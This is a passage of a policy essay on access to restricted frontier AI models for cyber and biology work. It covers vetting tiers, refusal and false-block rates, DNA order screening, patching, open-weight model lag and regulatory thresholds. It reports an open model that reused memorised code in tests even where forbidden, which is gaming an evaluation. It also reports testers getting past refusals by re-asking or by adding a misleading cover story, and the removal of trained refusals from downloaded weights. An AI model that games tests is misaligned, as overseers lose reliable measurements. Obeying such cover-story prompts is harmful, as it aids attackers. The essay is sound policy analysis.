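Withholding Mythos Preview was the bluntest of the three. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says that Anthropic began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations. Everyone else was unable to use the model, even for ordinary writing and research. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic explained that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. In the meantime, it planned to add more organisations, giving priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

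Fable 5 followed in June, with safeguards that were strong but not very precise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that they triggered on about 5% of a typical user's requests. He defended the release anyway, arguing that without it users would, in practice, get the older model all the time instead of 5% of the time. He is right if the choice is between Fable and no release. But Fable blocks most biology research tasks, so it is hardly better than Opus 5 for a biologist's research.

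OpenAI gave Astra first to vetted participants in Daybreak, which annoyed many paying ChatGPT customers. Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" within hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Most of these customers only had to wait, but independent security researchers have a more lasting problem. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says that Blue leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place unless the user belongs to an organisation approved for Red, and that GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red. So a researcher working alone can pass every identity check and still get the same Astra as the public, though Blue reduces refusals on some less capable models.

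OpenAI also rates the most powerful version, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, and in November released it only to selected Red customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks.

### Who qualifies as a defender

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the most detailed public rules, which cover Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models.

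| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | None |

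The lowest tier is fairly easy to join. An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID, a description of the work and possibly a live selfie. All members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

Red Team access is much harder for a small firm to get. An established testing company can qualify with one credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. It also needs background checks and organisation-controlled devices. A skilled tester who works alone can't qualify without one of those credentials. A new firm could lose business during its first year because older competitors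 can use a better model.

Security firms mostly work for clients, and using a model for client work requires separate approval. Anthropic now accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model and deliver the finished work. It also accepts applications for some tightly limited products, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using their access for outside customers and directs them to a partner programme.

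Students have no category of their own. A university can apply as an organisation, but the Red Team requirements suit professional teams, not a class learning penetration testing. OpenAI also requires individual applicants to be at least 18. Beginners will find it harder to gain experience if the best tools are open only to people who already have it. The loss is probably modest while older models are good enough for teaching, but it could grow if employers start to expect familiarity with the restricted models.

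Foreign researchers face more uncertainty. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide, says that only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 as of September. The criteria Anthropic published in October are broader. The company considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but a researcher in Brazil, for example, can't tell from the criteria whether she would qualify. Meanwhile, members of the original Mythos Preview group move to the highest tier without a new review for current models.

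A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Publishing approval rates by country and organisation size would at least show whether the rules exclude more people than intended. Government involvement in the top tier raises the same problem as the government's choice of trusted partners under Order 14409.

### Blocked requests, rightly and wrongly

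The companies' figures show that safeguards stop most direct requests for dangerous help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98.5% of the advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's test, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% in a different test in which people tried to persuade it to comply. But OpenAI designed the first test to measure how well its models serve authorised researchers, and refusals that would rightly block a criminal are errors when the person asking is a defender.

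Even specialists used to have many requests refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of requests, and researchers complained. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) reports that the latest version completed 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of those for authorised attacks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

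Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone use it to look for flaws in source code. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

Anthropic says that the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared must have been unnecessary, and roughly half of Fable 5.1's blocks would have been mistakes or excessive caution. The mix of requests may also have changed between the two counts. The fall in blocks also doesn't show what share of harmless requests the filters still stop. No outside body seems to have published a comparable error rate for these models, so customers have to rely on the developer's claims.

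### Why a small error rate affects many people

Almost everyone who uses a popular model is harmless, so most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter are harmless too. To use invented numbers, suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Each day, the filter would block 990 dangerous requests and about 500,000 harmless ones.

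| | Requests per day | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 499,995 | 99,499,005 |

Only about one blocked request in 500 is dangerous. Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.2% would still leave about 200 harmless requests blocked for every dangerous one. A developer that closed accounts after one block would punish innocent people nearly every time, which is a good reason to look for repeated suspicious behaviour before acting.

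Wrongful blocks can also fall mostly on one group of users even when the average error rate is low. Suppose 1 million of the 100 million harmless requests come from security professionals, and the filter blocks 30% of theirs but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still about 0.5%, but the professionals account for 300,000 of the roughly 498,000 wrongful blocks.

This is the best argument for vetted access. If the developer could verify all of those professionals and stop blocking their legitimate work, wrongful blocks would fall by about 60% without any change to the restrictions on everyone else. If it could verify only half of them, wrongful blocks would fall by about 30%. The benefit depends on how many real defenders get through the application process, so how the scheme treats small firms and individuals affects how well it works.

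### Safeguards that fail

Determined people can sometimes get past safeguards, as sophisticated attackers did in tests that the International AI Safety Report described. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

Vetting also makes approved accounts worth stealing. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even its lowest tier to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys. An approved employee could still misuse the model, and monitoring might not catch it in time.

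The less restricted models can also cause trouble without any malicious user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face breach. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model now checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. The article also reports that some researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. No access programme can solve that problem, so governments also need defences that don't depend on the model.

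### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence usually needs to obtain the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If an order matches, an employee can ask what the work is for and contact the customer's institution before shipping it. This screening works equally well whether the customer got the idea from a textbook or an AI model.

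Screening DNA orders also affects far fewer people than filtering a chatbot, and those customers normally have a laboratory and a delivery address. A false alarm may delay an experiment, but a supplier can have an expert look at the order, which a developer can't do for half a million blocked requests a day.

The main weakness of screening is that it works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Some laboratories also have their own machines for making DNA. Lists of known threats are less useful against new sequences, which biological design tools may make more common. Screening does nothing about chemical weapons or microbes collected from nature.

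US rules on screening synthetic DNA orders were unsettled at the end of 2025. The Biden administration's 2024 framework made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened both orders and customers, but it didn't bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025, President Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline and had published no replacement by the end of the year, which left screening largely to the suppliers' own policies.

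In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require synthetic DNA suppliers to screen orders. Congress or the science office may have acted since then. A legal duty on every supplier would close the most obvious gap, and it is easier to justify than most restrictions on AI because its value doesn't depend on how much AI models help attackers.

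### Repairing software faster

The equivalent for cyberattacks is to fix the software flaws that attackers use. Frontier models have made finding them cheap. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to The Vanguard USA, the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

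Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it, and the reports disagree about how many have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all of the flaws. The Indian Express says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes, and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The second account is more plausible because people still have to review each change to such widely used software.

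Some evidence suggests that repeated searches make software safer. According to Help Net Security, Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 found bugs at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, so a new model may find bugs in a program where the previous one found none. Maintainers will probably have to repeat the search with each new generation.

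Many of these maintainers are volunteers, so money may help more than another rule. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes a fund for open-source repairs that Anthropic supports, and OpenAI says it does some of this work for free. Governments could pay for more of it, and the Treasury's clearinghouse under Order 14409 could help distribute the fixes. Governments could also put duties on manufacturers, as the EU did in its 2024 Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of connected products to supply security updates for a set period. That doesn't help a hospital whose equipment is already too old to update, so public money to replace it would probably protect patients more than a slightly stricter chatbot filter.

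## What happens when frontier capabilities reach cheaper and open models?

Open-weight models currently match the cyber abilities of frontier models about four to seven months later, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Frontier regulation can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, which is much easier in software than in biology.

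### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

A model that is no longer at the frontier can be as dangerous as before, because the danger depends on what an attacker can do with it and what defenders can stop. Helen Toner therefore distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Tracking how fast AI is advancing is a frontier target, and a government can do it by watching the few largest training runs. To stop novices from hacking the power grid, which is a fixed-capability target, it has to worry about every model capable enough to help them, and the cost of building one falls quickly after the first developer succeeds.

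Proposals often conflate the most advanced models with the most dangerous ones. Maldonado wants regulators to identify the models that represent "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks". In 2027 the same few models may fit both descriptions, but the two groups will soon differ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model needs a score of 100 on some test to take over a typical hospital's network. The best closed model reaches 100 in January 2027, and the best score then rises by 20 points a year. Open models trail by six months, and the cheap models inside ordinary products trail by a year. One rule, the relative line, covers any model within five points of the best, and another, the fixed line, covers any model that scores at least 100.

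| January | Best closed model | Best open model | Typical cheap model | Relative line | Models at or above the fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 1 |
| 2028 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 115 | 15 |
| 2029 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 135 | 80 |
| 2030 | 160 | 150 | 140 | 155 | 250 |

In January 2027 both rules cover the same model. A year later the relative line has risen to 115, so the model's developer no longer has duties under that rule, although the model can still attack the hospital just as well. The relative rule never covers the open models, because they are always ten points behind.

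The fixed rule still covers the first model, as well as the open ones. But by 2028 it also covers the cheap model in a letting agency's correspondence software, and by 2030 it covers 250 models, most of which people use for ordinary work. This is a nuisance if the rule only requires a report, but if it requires developers to vet their users, a requirement designed for one laboratory now applies to office software.

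Neither rule adjusts for changes in the hospital's defenses. Suppose that by January 2029 hospitals have replaced enough old equipment that an attacker needs a model that scores 125. Officials could then raise the fixed line to 125, which would exempt the first model and the cheap ones because they no longer threaten the hospital. The relative line rises every year even if the hospital has done nothing.

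### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open model matches, then counting the months between their releases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) applies this method to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. But the estimates for single models are rough. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, the closed model released three days later, scored 158.2, within that range.

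The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model from April, to be about eight months behind the frontier overall.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most careful public comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that normally take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

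AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. So on long attacks, V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

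The biggest limitation is that AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump. In early July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that "nothing open-weight is close to" Mythos's skill at producing working exploits, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

That statement became doubtful within about three months, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The evaluator Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). No open model had completed any of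 Irregular's scenarios before Kimi K3 completed one in August. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals later ran a DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks.

| Test | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exploit attempts | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Vals' two simulated networks | DeepSeek: 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
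| Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a slightly different test |

Open models seem to be close behind frontier models at single steps but further behind at long attacks. Vals found the same pattern within its test. On the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21.

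GLM-5.3's score at finding flaws may also overstate its skill. When Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, it found that the model had used code remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model kept doing so in another test that forbade it. Closed models also recall code, so it isn't clear whether correcting for this would widen or narrow the gap between them and GLM-5.3.

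Overall estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind frontier models in cyber capability also differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months, while the US standards agency NIST put it at about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Governments should probably plan for the shorter figure, since being caught unprepared would do more harm than preparing too early.

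Open models are also cheap. In Vals' test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least 15 DeepSeek attempts for the price of the most expensive OpenAI one. And attackers won't need a data centre for long, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

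### What regulators lose when the weights are public

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with one letter because every request to the model went through Anthropic's computers. A similar letter about GLM-5.3 would achieve very little. It could bind American companies that host the model, but neither the department nor Z.ai can delete the copies people have already downloaded.

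Trained refusals are the only one of the usual safeguards that stays in a downloaded copy of a model. Anyone with the weights can usually train them away, but often doesn't need to. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's tests, it refused openly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when the tester added a misleading cover story.

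A released model can also become more dangerous without any action by its developer, because other people improve the software around it or spend more on running it. Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours for the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex when the researchers let it process five times as much text. Further training can also improve a model a lot. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai improved the model's coding and agentic work purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could try the same with either model. A test done at release can therefore understate the danger a model later poses, when it is too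 late to act on the result.

The leading open models in these comparisons all come from Chinese companies, which makes them harder to regulate under American or European law. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks adds only about a tenth to a four-month lag, but the delay shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes release a model in stages without a foreign government ordering it.

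### The benefits of open models, and the policy options

Hugging Face's experience in July is a good argument for open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a leading US model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines, according to TechNode (2026).

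Companies can also run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 would have valued that stability in June. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's. Low prices also help small defenders. Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents for each flaw of one common type it detected, roughly an eighth of what frontier models cost.

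Banning open models would sacrifice all of this, so governments have reason to try narrower measures first. They could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, with its refusals trained away and good tools attached, since attackers will use it that way. If the model did too well on these tests, the developer could offer it only as a hosted service until defences improved. Developers could also leave some dangerous biology out of the training data, though this would work less well for hacking, which overlaps heavily with programming. These measures would bind domestic developers most, and a country that applied them alone might lose its open-model industry to China.

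A government can regulate the cloud companies that host foreign models, or it can negotiate with other governments. American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored whether their governments could cooperate against misuse of AI by non-state groups. The two countries share an interest in this, since a terrorist group could use a Chinese model against China. But cooperation against terrorists would not necessarily extend to espionage, which both governments practise.

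The most ambitious option is nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Toner discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and add technical safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper on extraordinary intervention warns that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation.

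### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks AI nonproliferation would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

But she thinks governments should use the lag between frontier models and widely available ones to prepare. She calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", because during it governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection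 of outbreaks, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, alongside the screening of DNA orders. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

She also favours lengthening the buffer, either by modestly delaying the spread of new capabilities or by forecasting them earlier. Frontier regulation can help with both, because tests give early warning of new capabilities and staged releases give defenders a head start. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control impedes good uses as well as bad ones. They wanted governments to reduce the harm from whatever does spread.

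Some evidence suggests that defenders use the buffer. Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large US firms that received Mythos Preview in April. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which are probably a fairer match, the increase was about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and the paper counts disclosed flaws, not how many customers installed the repairs. The 13, which include Apple and Google, are also among the best-equipped defenders in the world.

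The objection that the buffer is too short is much more convincing for everyone else, especially small hospitals with old equipment. Security fixes can even help attackers for a while. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes faster or hiding them until the update is ready.

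Toner largely accepts this. She writes that the buffer may be too short or the adaptations too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. If AI advances very quickly, she thinks our chances are poor. A commenter on her essay asked why, in that case, governments shouldn't slow frontier development instead. That could give defenders more time before each new ability appears, as long as the companies and countries behind the leaders didn't use the slowdown to catch up.

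The problem is worse in biology. AISI says its results support no inference about abilities other than cyber, so the open-model lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in cyber. OpenAI has applied the level it calls "High" to its leading models since July 2025. If the lag in biology were also about seven months, open models would have reached that level by about February 2026. Seven months is enough time to buy masks but far too little to develop a universal flu vaccine. Governments therefore have to fund the slow projects now, without waiting for a specific warning, and treat any lag as extra time. Biological misuse is also harder to detect when people run models on their own hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that locally run models have ended any hope of detecting it or enforcing safeguards, and that governance based on nuclear inspections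 is no longer sufficient.

Toner's argument covers only misuse. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, so people who accept her argument still have reason to monitor frontier models.

### When should the threshold move?

Officials should raise a cyber threshold when defences improve, and they can test for improvement fairly directly. They could take an old model such as Mythos Preview, remove its safeguards, give it the best available tools and run it each year against simulated networks that reflect organisations' current defences. The sample has to include badly maintained networks, because attackers choose those.

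Ten attempts wouldn't be enough, because a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures, that upper limit falls to 3%. If each run cost $168, as the median run on AISI's Zero Energy network did, 100 runs would cost $16,800, which is very little for a decision that affects hundreds of products.

Officials might also lift restrictions on a closed model because an equally capable open one exists. Blocking the closed model's customers then does little except inconvenience honest people. Anthropic made roughly this argument in June, when it said that much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the government. But officials should require proof that the open model is about as good at the whole attack. DeepSeek's 21 objectives out of 31 would not meet that standard. Officials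 should also record that they lifted the restrictions because of the open model, not because the closed one had become safer. Otherwise one company's careless release could be taken as evidence that all similar models are harmless. Incident-reporting duties could reasonably continue, since they barely burden users.

Officials should lower a threshold when weaker models start to cause serious harm, or when new tools make those models much more capable. Most ARTEX attacks used cheap models, which may already justify considering a lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its thresholds, and California's law requires only a yearly reassessment of its definitions. Because open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a capability could appear in a closed model just after one yearly review and be free to download well before the next. It would be better to hold a review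 every six months, plus an extra one whenever testers report a large jump in capability.

Lowering the regulatory line can't recall weights that are already public, so the threshold for publishing weights should be stricter than the one for offering a hosted service. Officials could, for example, require a model to fall short of the dangerous level by a margin that allows for a year of improvements in tools. This would keep some harmless models closed for a while, but their developers could publish them later.

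This works less well for biology, where nobody can safely rerun an attack to see whether defences have improved. Officials would have to measure the defences directly, for example by tracking the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, how quickly laboratories detect a new outbreak, and how long a vaccine takes to produce. Until those measures improve, a model's age is a poor reason to relax its biological safeguards, even after officials have relaxed its cyber safeguards.
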